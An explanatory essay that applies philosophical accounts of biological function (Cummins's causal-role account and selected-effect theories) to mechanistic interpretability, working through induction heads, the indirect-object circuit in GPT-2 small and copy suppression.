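# What a neural network component is for: causal-role and selected-effect accounts of function

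## Trained networks and three meanings of "function"

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets. Researchers who study the inside of trained networks often describe the parts as having jobs. They say, for example, that a neuron detects curves, that an attention head is for copying names, or that a circuit misfires. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that their field aims to "describe the function of different network components".

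Biologists speak about organs in much the same way. Since the 1970s, philosophers of biology have argued over what makes a statement like "the heart is for pumping blood" true. One of their two main answers is what the part contributes to the workings of the whole, and the other is the history that put the part there. For an ordinary machine, we can avoid this debate by asking an engineer what the gearbox is for. That mostly doesn't work for the parts of a neural network because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, developers design the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

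### Weights, activations and training

A network turns numbers into other numbers through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

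Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. At each position in the text it holds a vector, that is, a list of numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token at that position. Successive layers add to this vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a shared channel that the parts of a transformer read from and write to. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the arithmetic at each position is a plain sum:

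final vector = initial token vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a group of the neurons just described, and it processes each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the stream. It takes the dot products of the current position's query with the keys at this and earlier positions, and converts these scores into proportions that add up to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream. Saying that a head "attends to" an earlier token means only that the token's position receives a large proportion.

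Because the stream is a sum, researchers can isolate what a single head adds to it. But that contribution still depends on the rest of the network, since a head in a late layer computes its output from what the earlier layers have added.

At its last layer, the transformer converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. The loss measures how poor the prediction was. For language models, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 per cent and about 2.3 if it was 10 per cent.

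Training starts from random weights. The procedure computes the average loss on a batch of text, works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

With a weight of 2, a slope of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1.95. The procedure then repeats this on fresh text, many thousands of times or more. This is basic gradient descent, and practical versions add refinements. The network's training history consists of these updates and the data and objectives that produced them. The procedure doesn't assign a job to any neuron or head. Each weight changes according to its own slope, and any division of labour in the finished network results from those changes.

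### Components, and how researchers experiment on them

A component is any part of a network to which someone might attribute a function. Neurons and attention heads are the obvious candidates because the architecture already defines them as separate units. A neuron would be easy to label if it were strongly active on the word "blue" and nearly inactive otherwise, and if researchers could shift the output towards blue things by raising its activation. But many neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Researchers have therefore turned to units that do not coincide with single neurons.

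One such unit is a direction, a vector in the space of a layer's activations, which may cut across many neurons. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction in the residual stream along which researchers can push a language model towards or away from refusing requests. They add that finding it does not show that the model represents refusal only there. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network supposedly encodes, usually along a direction, such as "this text is in French". (Usage varies, and Barez and colleagues apply the word to the geometric structure in the activations instead.)

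A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a model uses a group of attention heads to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The same sentence can illustrate the two most common experiments. In an ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average, then measure what changes. For example, they might zero one head's output and see whether the model still favours "Mary". In activation patching, they replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. They could run the model on the sentence with "Anna" in place of "Mary", save one head's activation, and insert it into the run on the original sentence. If the answer shifts towards "Anna", that head's activation carries information about which name to produce.

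### What a part does and what it is for

Both experiments measure effects, but concluding that a head is for producing a particular effect takes a further step. That step is easy to miss because the word "function" has at least three meanings.

In mathematics, a function is a mapping, a rule that pairs each input with an output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) use the word this way in *Mechanistic?* when they define a causal mechanism as a function from some variables, the causes, to others, the outcomes. A whole network is a function in this sense, and so is every neuron in it. Even a neuron with random weights computes a definite mapping, so a mapping cannot malfunction.

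People also use "function" to mean what a part does (its activity or its effects on the things around it), and to mean what the part is for.

A part can have effects that it is not for. The heart, for example, pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Both effects are equally real and regular, and the sound is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope. Yet physiologists say that the heart is for pumping, not for thumping. A complete list of the heart's effects would include both, but the list alone would give no reason to single out either.

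1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025), a short introduction to purposes in biology, uses the same pair of effects to raise a puzzle. If the heart is for pumping, one might expect pumping to help explain why the heart exists. But a person's heart began to form before that person had any blood, so its own pumping cannot have helped to produce it. Unless the heart and its pumping are connected in some other way, saying that the heart has a purpose looks like a mere figure of speech.

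On the causal-role account, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, a part's function is what it does that helps explain a chosen capacity of the system containing it. The heart's function is to pump because pumping, unlike the sound of the heartbeat, helps explain how the body delivers oxygen and nutrients to its tissues.

On the selected-effect account, a part's function is the past effect that explains, through selection, why the part is there now. The account grew out of Larry Wright's work in the 1970s, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied it to natural selection. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but that isn't their function because it didn't help those animals survive or reproduce.

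The two accounts agree on the heart's function, but they explain different things. Cummins's account explains a capacity of the whole system, while the selected-effect account explains why the part is there. They therefore need different evidence. Ablating a component of a finished network gives direct evidence of what it contributes now, but little evidence of why training produced it. To learn that, researchers would need the network's training history.

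Philosophers commonly test an account of function against two demands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026), an account should separate genuine functions from accidental usefulness. Noses hold up glasses well, but that is not what noses are for. An account should also make sense of malfunction, the failure of a part to do what it is supposed to do. A diseased heart that pumps too weakly is malfunctioning and a kidney that pumps no blood is not, although neither delivers the required flow. To draw this contrast, an account has to let a part keep a function that it cannot currently perform.

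The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these two demands as canonical in the debate but not universally accepted, and Cummins openly rejects the one about malfunction. On his view, if a hole in the wall between a heart's chambers keeps it from circulating enough blood to sustain life, the heart simply lacks the function of doing so. An account can reject a demand, but its defenders still need to explain why doctors and engineers talk as if parts could fail. Someone who says that a circuit in a network "misfires" needs to give the same kind of explanation.

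### The induction head

The induction head is a standard example from language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as "a circuit whose function is to look back over the sequence". When the current token has occurred before, an induction head raises the probability of the token that followed it last time. For example, after the tokens "A B … A", it makes B more likely to come next.

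Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and treat each word as one token. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* divides the computation into three steps:

- A head in an early layer, a previous-token head, adds to the stream at each position information about the token just before it. The position of "sat" now carries a trace of "cat".
- At the second "cat", the induction head in a later layer compares its query with the keys at earlier positions. The trace left at "sat" gives a strong match, so the head attends to "sat".
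- The induction head writes to the stream in such a way that the logit of "sat" goes up.

Once "sat" is in place the same steps favour "on", then "the", and so the model can repeat a whole passage.

The computation needs two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the B position and the second A initially share no information, so an attention head has nothing to match until an earlier layer has moved some across. Its experiment used a transformer reduced to two layers, with one attention head each and no MLP blocks, trained to predict an item's label from earlier pairs of items and labels. The paper also stresses that induction heads are ordinary attention heads that acquire the mechanism during standard training.

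The rule works for any A and B, unlike a memorised table of common word pairs. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens shown twice, where knowledge of English doesn't help. An induction head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) turns the attention part of this test into a score between 0 and 1, averaged over 1,000 random sequences.

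Beyond describing what induction heads do, Olsson and colleagues argued that the heads also serve a wider function, in-context learning. By this they meant that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, which they measured as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. When they ablated induction heads in small models, much of this improvement disappeared. For large models they had mainly correlational evidence, and they called their overall case circumstantial.

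*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested the idea on larger networks. The researchers set the output of every induction head to zero in language models of three sizes, then had the models predict artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the model with 3 billion stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. This control matters because removing many heads of any kind might damage a network. The finding supports a role for induction heads in that task, but leaves open how much in-context learning in general depends on them. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares them with a rival candidate, heads whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task.

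The two demands apply to induction heads as they do to the heart. If a writer misspells a name early in a document, an induction head will tend to raise the probability of the same misspelling when the first part of the name comes up again. This is a regular effect of the head, but it may not be what the head is for. Or suppose the text continues "The cat slept". The head has promoted "sat", which made the model's prediction worse in this case. The head has still done its job if its function is to promote whatever followed last time, but it has failed if its function is to improve prediction. Whether that failure is a malfunction depends on the account of function.

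## Causal-role functions: Cummins's functional analysis

By the early 1970s, nearly every philosopher who wrote about functions assumed that a part's function explains why the part is there. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) rejected that assumption and set out the causal-role account. Philosophers also call causal-role functions "role functions" or "Cummins functions".

### Why Cummins separated function from origin

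One of the works Cummins criticized was a 1959 essay in which Carl Hempel tried to write functional explanations as logical arguments. For the heart, the argument is roughly this: A certain animal is in good working order. It can be in good working order only if its blood circulates. If it had a heart, its blood would circulate. Therefore it has a heart.

As Hempel recognised, the conclusion doesn't follow, because something else might be circulating the blood. The argument would be valid if we added the premise that blood circulates only in animals with hearts, but that premise is false, since artificial pumps can also circulate blood. Cummins added the example of the left kidney, whose function is to remove waste from the blood, even though a person with a healthy right kidney can manage without it. So a part can have a function without being necessary for the result.

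Cummins thought the deeper mistake was about what causes a part to be there. What a part does can explain why it is there if somebody put it there to do that. The upright piece of a sundial is there because its maker expected its shadow to show the time. But suppose the upright piece is really a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when a building collapsed, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. Telling the time is now the stone's function, but that isn't why the stone is there. Nobody installed hearts or chlorophyll either, so Cummins concluded that their functions cannot explain their presence.

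Cummins rejected the obvious reply that natural selection takes the place of the maker. His example was the contractile vacuole, a small sac that freshwater protozoans (single-celled organisms) use to expel excess water. Some marine protozoans have the same sac, although their problem is too little water. He argued that both kinds have it because they inherited a genetic plan that specifies it. Selection can eliminate some plans from a population but cannot change any of them, so on his view it explains why protozoans with vacuoles are still around, but not why a given protozoan has one.

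McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, found Cummins's criticism of the older theories generally convincing but argued that Cummins had misrepresented how evolutionary explanations use functions. Cummins's own proposal doesn't depend on who is right about this, because it concerns what hearts contribute and not why animals have them.

### The definition

Cummins modeled his account on the assembly line. To explain how a line can produce a radio, we divide the work into tasks, identify which worker or machine can do each one, and describe the order of the tasks. A worker can do many things, such as solder and whistle, but her function on the line is whatever we cite when we explain how the line makes the radio.

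The general definition uses the Greek letters φ (phi) and ψ (psi) as stand-ins for verbs:

*x* functions as a φ in *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of *s*'s capacity to ψ, if and only if

- *x* can φ in *s*, and
- *A* adequately explains how *s* can ψ, partly by appeal to *x*'s ability to φ in *s*.

Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, works through the definition with the usual example of the heart:

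- *s* is the containing system, here the circulatory system.
- ψ is the capacity of the system that we want to explain, here delivering oxygen and calories to the tissues.
- *x* is the part, here the heart.
- φ is something the part can do within the system, here pumping blood.
- *A* is the explanation. It breaks the delivery of oxygen and calories down into what the parts can do (the heart pumps, the arteries convey, the kidneys filter, the valves keep the blood flowing one way) and describes how these activities fit together.

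The investigator chooses the capacity ψ, which doesn't have to benefit anyone. Cummins imagined that flying had stopped helping pigeons to survive, perhaps because they had plenty of food and no serious predators. Biologists would still want to know how pigeons fly, and the function of the wings would still be to enable flight. Once the investigator has chosen a capacity, however, the rest can be tested. The part must have the ability that the analysis cites, and the analysis must explain the capacity.

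The same part can have a different function when we explain a different capacity ψ. To explain how a doctor can detect a faulty valve with a stethoscope, we analyze a system that includes the doctor, the stethoscope and the patient, and we appeal to the sounds that the heart makes. Relative to this analysis, the heart functions as a noise-maker. Cummins thought that "the heart functions as a pump" sounds true on its own only because everyone already has the circulation of the blood in mind.

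For the induction head, let *s* be a transformer and ψ its capacity to continue a random sequence of tokens that has already appeared once in its context. We explain ψ by appealing to the head's copying, so copying is the head's function relative to that explanation. Copying is also its function relative to an explanation of how the model reproduces a writer's misspelling. The definition gives no reason to treat one capacity rather than the other as what the head is really for.

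### Does everything have a function?

According to the liberality objection, this permissive account assigns functions to too many parts and effects. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the example of the heart's mass, which helps explain a person's total weight. If a 300-gram heart helps explain why someone weighs 70 kilograms, the definition seems to make weighing 300 grams a function of the heart, which no physiologist would accept.

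Cummins had anticipated the problem with an example of his own. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together these sounds produce a "circulatory noise", to which the heart contributes the throb. All of this is true, and it has the form of a functional analysis. To show what is wrong with it, Cummins gave three marks of an analysis worth having:

- The capacities that the analysis cites are less sophisticated than the capacity it explains.
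- They are also different in kind from it.
- The parts have a complex organisation.

He regarded the marks as connected, because the wider the gap between what the parts can do and what the whole can do, the more the organisation of the parts has to explain. A computer that solves logic problems rates highly on all of them. Its parts do little more than store ones and zeros, and their arrangement provides nearly all of the explanation. The circulatory noise rates poorly because it is a sound made up of other sounds, and Sober's example rates even lower because a total weight is just the sum of the weights of the parts.

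These marks come in degrees, so they do not draw a line between functions and mere effects. Cummins wrote that talk of functions "makes less and less sense" as organisation matters less, and he called this philosophically disappointing but unavoidable. In a footnote he allowed that producing a throbbing sound may be the heart's function relative to some analysis. Critics who want a definition that rules out such cases will not be satisfied, though Cummins does offer them a way to rank analyses and a reason to ignore the lowest-ranked ones.

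In *Function Without Purpose*, the philosopher Amundson and the biologist Lauder (1994) considered that enough. They judged Cummins's account by its use in science. Critics had complained that the account would give clouds the function of making rain. Amundson and Lauder replied that scientists don't analyse clouds this way, because the analysis would be of no interest by Cummins's own standards. They also borrowed an observation from Millikan's defence of selected-effect functions, that in our world only products of selection have interesting Cummins functions. (She includes artefacts, because their makers have a history of selection.) This reply depends on what our world happens to contain, so it would be weaker in a field where complicated arrangements of parts arose easily, as they may in neural networks.

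### The anatomist's jaw

Amundson and Lauder argued mainly that biologists already use causal-role functions and could not do without them. Their example is a fish whose jaws crush snails. In a simple jaw, one strong muscle would force two bones together. Calling this the muscle's function would be true but hardly informative, since the muscle does much the same thing as the jaw.

Suppose instead that the jaw rolls and grinds in three dimensions, and that the muscle is far too weak to crush anything. When it contracts, it must pull one bone into position at a particular moment in the cycle, so that the bone can support part of the grinding movement. This contribution is much simpler than crushing and different in kind, and we can understand it only by knowing how the other muscles and bones move. The anatomist may have chosen this jaw because the fish eats snails, but that fact plays no part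 in the analysis. If the fish turned out to use its jaws to make mating sounds too, the muscle's function in crushing would stay the same.

Anatomists can measure such functions in the laboratory, but finding out what a structure was selected for is much harder. Amundson and Lauder illustrated this with insect wings. In 1985 the biologists Joel Kingsolver and Mimi Koehl tested models of insects with short wings, like those the earliest winged insects might have had. The short wings gave no aerodynamic advantage but helped warm the body. Selection may therefore have favoured wings first for temperature control and only later for flight, once wings had become larger. Nobody can say when the change took place, but an anatomist can work out how a wing produces lift without settling any of this. Amundson and Lauder did not reject selected-effect functions, but their main reservation was that biologists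 can seldom establish them.

However, anatomists don't use "function" exactly as Cummins defines it. Amundson and Lauder noted that some anatomists include capacities that an animal never uses. They might study how a muscle behaves at 40 per cent of its resting length, even if it never contracts by more than 10 per cent in life. Cummins counts only the capacities that an explanation cites. Neander (2017) goes further in *Functional analysis and the species design*, arguing that the notions of function used to explain how bodies and brains operate are not the one Cummins originally defined. One of the notions she identifies, the normal-proper function, may be a selected-effect function.

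### Craver: roles in a hierarchy of mechanisms

Craver accepted Cummins's basic idea but thought that the three marks were only signs of a good analysis. Cummins never explained what makes one capacity "different in type" from another, or what counts as organisation. To fix this, Craver restricted the account to mechanisms, which are collections of parts whose activities are organised to produce a regular result.

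He contrasts a circulatory system with a glass of gin. If you stir the gin or swap one spoonful for another, the volume stays the same. If you swap a heart for a kidney, or change the order in which blood passes through the organs, circulation stops. A mechanism depends on where its parts are, when they act and which other parts they act on. This gives a clearer reason for setting Sober's example aside, because a body's weight, like the volume of the gin, does not depend on how the parts are arranged. The contrast also shows how experiments can establish a part's role. Researchers remove, add, move or substitute parts and see what happens to the whole.

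Craver also pointed out that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, so we can describe what a part does in three ways. We can describe the heart in isolation by saying that it contracts. We can describe its role in the body by saying that its contractions pump blood, which they could not do without blood and suitably connected vessels. We can also describe the mechanism inside it by explaining how its muscle fibres produce the contractions. The description in isolation doesn't reveal the part's role. Someone may know that a spark plug makes sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine.

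The upward view has to stop somewhere, and Craver held that the stopping point depends on what investigators want to understand. That may be a harmful process such as heart disease, which also has mechanisms, and cholesterol has a role in them. He therefore called roles perspectival, meaning that they depend on a choice of topic. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* objects that if functions are perspectival, the levels of the hierarchy are too, because scientists use functions to decide where a mechanism begins and ends. If this is right, the hierarchy isn't simply there to be discovered, though the causal relations among the parts could still be.

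### Fixed and changing roles in the brain

A further difficulty for neuroscientists is that a part of the brain may do different things at different times. Neurons in area MT, a visual region, fire in response to the direction and speed of motion, and they respond in the same way to depth. Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, describes the resulting debate between invariantists, who hold that a brain part has the same function in every context, and contextualists, who hold that its function changes with context.

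Barack discusses Charles Rathkopf and Daniel Burnston in connection with the contextualist view. Rathkopf has argued that many hypotheses about brain function have to mention passing conditions in the environment. Burnston holds that any account of what MT contributes to perception and behaviour has to vary with what the animal is seeing and doing. He rejects the reply that MT has a fixed set of abilities and uses different ones at different times, because a list of abilities does not tell us what MT is contributing in a given case.

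Barack takes a middle position by distinguishing competence from performance. A speaker who makes a slip still knows the language, and MT retains the ability to signal motion even when nothing in view is moving. Which function MT performs depends on the context, but the set of functions it is competent to perform may not. Against Burnston, he argues that neuroscientists want explanations that hold across many occasions, including some on which the part fails. Cummins's definition fits Barack's view better here, since it requires only that the part *can* φ in the system.

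The nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, is a harder case. Sheila Reynolds and Kent Berridge (2008) injected a drug into this region in rats. At many sites in the middle of the region, the drug made the rats eat or drink in quiet, home-like surroundings and behave fearfully in a noisy room. It would be odd to say that such a site always has both the function of producing desire and the function of producing dread.

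Barack's solution is to include the circumstances in the description of the function. A car's piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air when the car accelerates, and in some vehicles it compresses air when the driver brakes. Even during acceleration, the piston still has the capacity to compress air for braking. Similarly, a rat in a noisy room has a site that would produce desire if the rat were at home. This removes the contradiction but also narrows the gap between the two camps, since both now mention the context. They differ mainly over whether a change of context changes the part's function or only determines which function it performs.

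Some changes do alter what a part can do. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, helps to direct both eye movements and attention. Barack imagines a case in which joining the attention network cuts the colliculus off from the nerves that control the eyes. The colliculus would then lose its competence to guide eye movements. He concludes that a claim about competence must specify the network the part belongs to.

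Barack leaves open whether functions are causal roles or selected effects. But his notion of competence requires a standard for distinguishing a part that fails at its function from one that never had it, and he suggests that this standard could come from evolution, development or learning, among other sources. These are facts about the part's history, which Cummins left out of his definition. A causal-role theorist who adopts Barack's distinction has to find the standard elsewhere, and also needs one to claim that a part has malfunctioned.

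## How interpretability research assigns roles to components

Interpretability researchers rarely mention Cummins, but their usual methods lead to claims that fit his definition. They choose something a network can do, find the components this ability depends on, and name each component after what it contributes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make the link to philosophy explicit in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They argue that the field is looking for mechanistic explanations, and that researchers must determine what a part contributes to the larger system's behaviour to understand its role.

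The procedure has five steps, which correspond to the letters in Cummins's definition:

- Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that call for it, and a number that measures how well the network does. This settles the system *s* and the capacity ψ.
- They divide the network into components, which are the candidates for *x*.
- They intervene on the components to find out which ones affect the number.
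- They describe what each of these components does, which is φ.
- They test whether the components and descriptions together account for the behaviour, in other words whether the analysis *A* explains ψ.

In a well-known early example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes one type of sentence. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use it and the same task to try out new methods.

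### Choosing the capacity

The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues called it indirect object identification, because the model has to name the person who receives the drink (the indirect object) and not the person who gives it (the subject). They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model as follows:

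logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

The logit difference ignores every token except the two names. On average, the model gave the right name a probability of only 49 per cent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model on the task. So the capacity ψ that Wang and colleagues set out to explain was preferring one name to the other, which is narrower than completing the sentence correctly. The choice of score also affects which components can have a role, because a head that raised both logits equally, perhaps by making the model expect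 a name, would leave the difference unchanged.

### Finding the heads that matter

Wang and colleagues used the model's attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers, as their components. They did not include the MLP blocks, although the model could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP block after the first.

Researchers need to intervene on a component because it may carry information that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. Similarly, researchers can often train a small program to read some property of a sentence from a network's activations, even if that property makes no difference to the output.

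Wang and colleagues intervened by activation patching. They paired each test sentence with one that had the same structure but three unrelated names, so that neither remaining name was the obvious answer. For each head, they patched in its activation from the second sentence and compared the scores:

effect of patching *x* = average logit difference after the replacement − average logit difference before it

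If patching one head lowered the average from 3.56 to 2.56, the effect would be −1, and we would conclude that the head had been helping.

The result depends on both sentences, so the choice of the second narrows ψ further. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate this with "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Patching between these two can show which components make the difference between "Paris" and "Rome", but not which components make the model answer with a city, because both sentences call for one.

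Ordinary patching also mixes up direct and indirect effects, since changing one head's output also changes what later heads compute. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. It replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes, such as the route to the logits that bypasses all other attention heads. On this direct route, patching any of three heads caused a large drop in the logit difference, while patching either L10H7 or L11H10 (layer and head numbers, counted from zero) caused a large increase. The researchers then looked for earlier heads that influenced the three helpful ones, and continued backwards through the network.

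### Naming the roles

They ended up with a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes:

| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the position of the next token |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and also signal the repetition |
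| S-inhibition heads | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if researchers remove the name movers |

The heads in all but the last two classes carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. This is the analysis *A*, and it does well by Cummins's standards. Each head does something simpler than identifying indirect objects, such as copying whatever it attends to, and the heads accomplish the task only because of how they feed into one another.

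The researchers also had to show that each head does what its name suggests. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens this output promoted most. It was more than 95 per cent of the time for all three name movers, but less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Wang and colleagues concluded that induction heads perform a different function in this circuit from the one Olsson and colleagues originally described. In the original description, these heads raise the logit of the token that followed last time in a repeated sequence. Here that token would be "went", which does not help the model choose between Mary and John. Wang and colleagues found that the later heads use the output of the induction heads and duplicate token heads as a pointer to the position of the first "John".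 When they patched in outputs from sentences with a different position for the repeated name, the logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8 per cent as large. We should expect such cases under Cummins's definition, since the same head can contribute to different capacities in different ways.

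### Testing the whole account

To find out whether the circuit was enough for the task, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, by replacing the head's activation with an average over the sentences with three unrelated names. They wrote F(C) for the average logit difference that the circuit C achieves on its own, and F(M) for that of the full model M. They called the test faithfulness:

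|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46

The circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came closer to the model's value, with a gap of only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be at least as good an account, although it is less thorough.

For this reason, the researchers added a second test, completeness. If the account includes every component that matters, then removing the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the model should affect both equally:

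incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads left a small gap between the full circuit's score and the model's, and a much larger gap for the smaller circuit. But a search for the sets that would make the gap as wide as possible found a gap of 3.09 for the full circuit, 87 per cent of the model's original score. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the account leaves out.

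Wang and colleagues also used the account to predict mistakes. If the circuit works by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They put an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John hands something over, and the model assigned a higher probability to the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of these passages. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. This supports the central role of repetition, although Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing about the circuit.

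Even a perfect match in outputs would not establish the components' roles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they also go through the same internal steps. Attributing a causal-role function to a component requires explanatory faithfulness, because it means claiming that the component's activity is part of how this model does the task. The path-patching results provide some evidence of explanatory faithfulness, but they do not rule out a different account that fits equally well.

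### What activates a component and what it causes

Researchers can describe a component by what activates it or by what its activation causes. Sharkey and colleagues treat these as separate questions and recommend answering both.

The simplest way to find out what a component responds to is to collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what they have in common, but the answer can depend heavily on where the inputs come from. In a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Sharkey and colleagues, people interpreted directions in the language model BERT and gave very different meanings to the same direction when the examples came from different datasets. Researchers can even find plausible labels for directions they have picked arbitrarily.

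To assign a component a causal-role function, we need to know what it contributes to the model's processing. If an attention head is active on computer code, we still don't know what it contributes when the model processes code. Attention patterns have the same limitation. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured how strongly heads attend to the preceding token, and considered this pattern necessary but not sufficient to establish the heads' function.

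Mechanistic Validity's *Implementational Mode*, a web page that sets out standards of evidence for claims about components, treats a label such as "name mover" as a hypothesis. To support it, researchers should specify the operation precisely, predict the component's output on inputs they did not use to find the component, and test whether the behaviour survives when they replace the component with an artificial version. The page cites Cummins but uses "function" to mean the operation a component performs on its own input, and it puts the component's contribution to a longer procedure in a separate category. This usage is closer to the mathematical sense of "function", or to Craver's description of a heart in isolation, than to Cummins's definition, which also covers what the operation contributes to the whole.

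A component's contribution is easy to describe slightly wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the Mary-and-John circuit, written by OpenAI's model GPT-5, in which the S-inhibition heads "actively suppress" the logit of the subject's name. According to Wang and colleagues, these heads change where the name movers attend, and the name movers then affect the logits. Under both descriptions, ablating the S-inhibition heads would lower the score. Path patching can tell the descriptions apart because it isolates the route through the name movers.

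### How one head's label changed

L10H7 was one of the two negative name movers, the heads that lowered the logit of the correct answer. It's hard to give such a head a role in choosing "Mary", since the model chooses "Mary" despite it. The head helps to explain why the average logit difference is only 3.56, but not how the model gets the answer right. Wang and colleagues speculated that it might help the model to "hedge", so that confident mistakes would result in a lower loss.

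In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head on ordinary text from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They found a pattern that is not specific to names. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers called this copy suppression. In the sentence about the drink, the name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the text, so L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary".

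The researchers supported the new label by sampling predictions from the 5 per cent that the head affected most. Of those sampled, 80 per cent were cases of copy suppression. They also examined the head's weights. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token would make it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For 95.7 per cent, a strong prediction of a token would make the head attend to that token more than to any other.

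Next, they measured how much of the head's effect the label covers. They removed everything that the head writes directly to the output except what counts as copy suppression, and compared the result with removing its whole direct effect:

share explained = 1 − (D_partial ÷ D_full)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far an ablation shifts the model's predicted probabilities, averaged over the text. D_partial is the shift when only the head's copy suppression is kept, and D_full is the shift when the whole head is ablated. If the head only suppressed copies, D_partial would be zero and the share would be 100 per cent. The researchers obtained 76.9 per cent.

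The share of L10H7's effect that the ablation preserved depends on the measure. It was 82 per cent for the average change in loss, but only 45 per cent when every change counted as positive, so that improvements and harms could not cancel out. The head makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, and copy suppression accounts less well for cases in which the head isn't very useful. The same type of ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a high percentage is weaker evidence than it may seem, although L10H7 scored higher than any of them.

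In the sentence about the drink, L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit under both labels. The label changed because McDougall and colleagues were explaining a different capacity, predicting ordinary text, to which the head does contribute. On repeated random sequences, the head also lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would promote, and does so more strongly than any other head in the model. McDougall and colleagues concluded that components can seem to follow a task-specific procedure when they are doing something more general.

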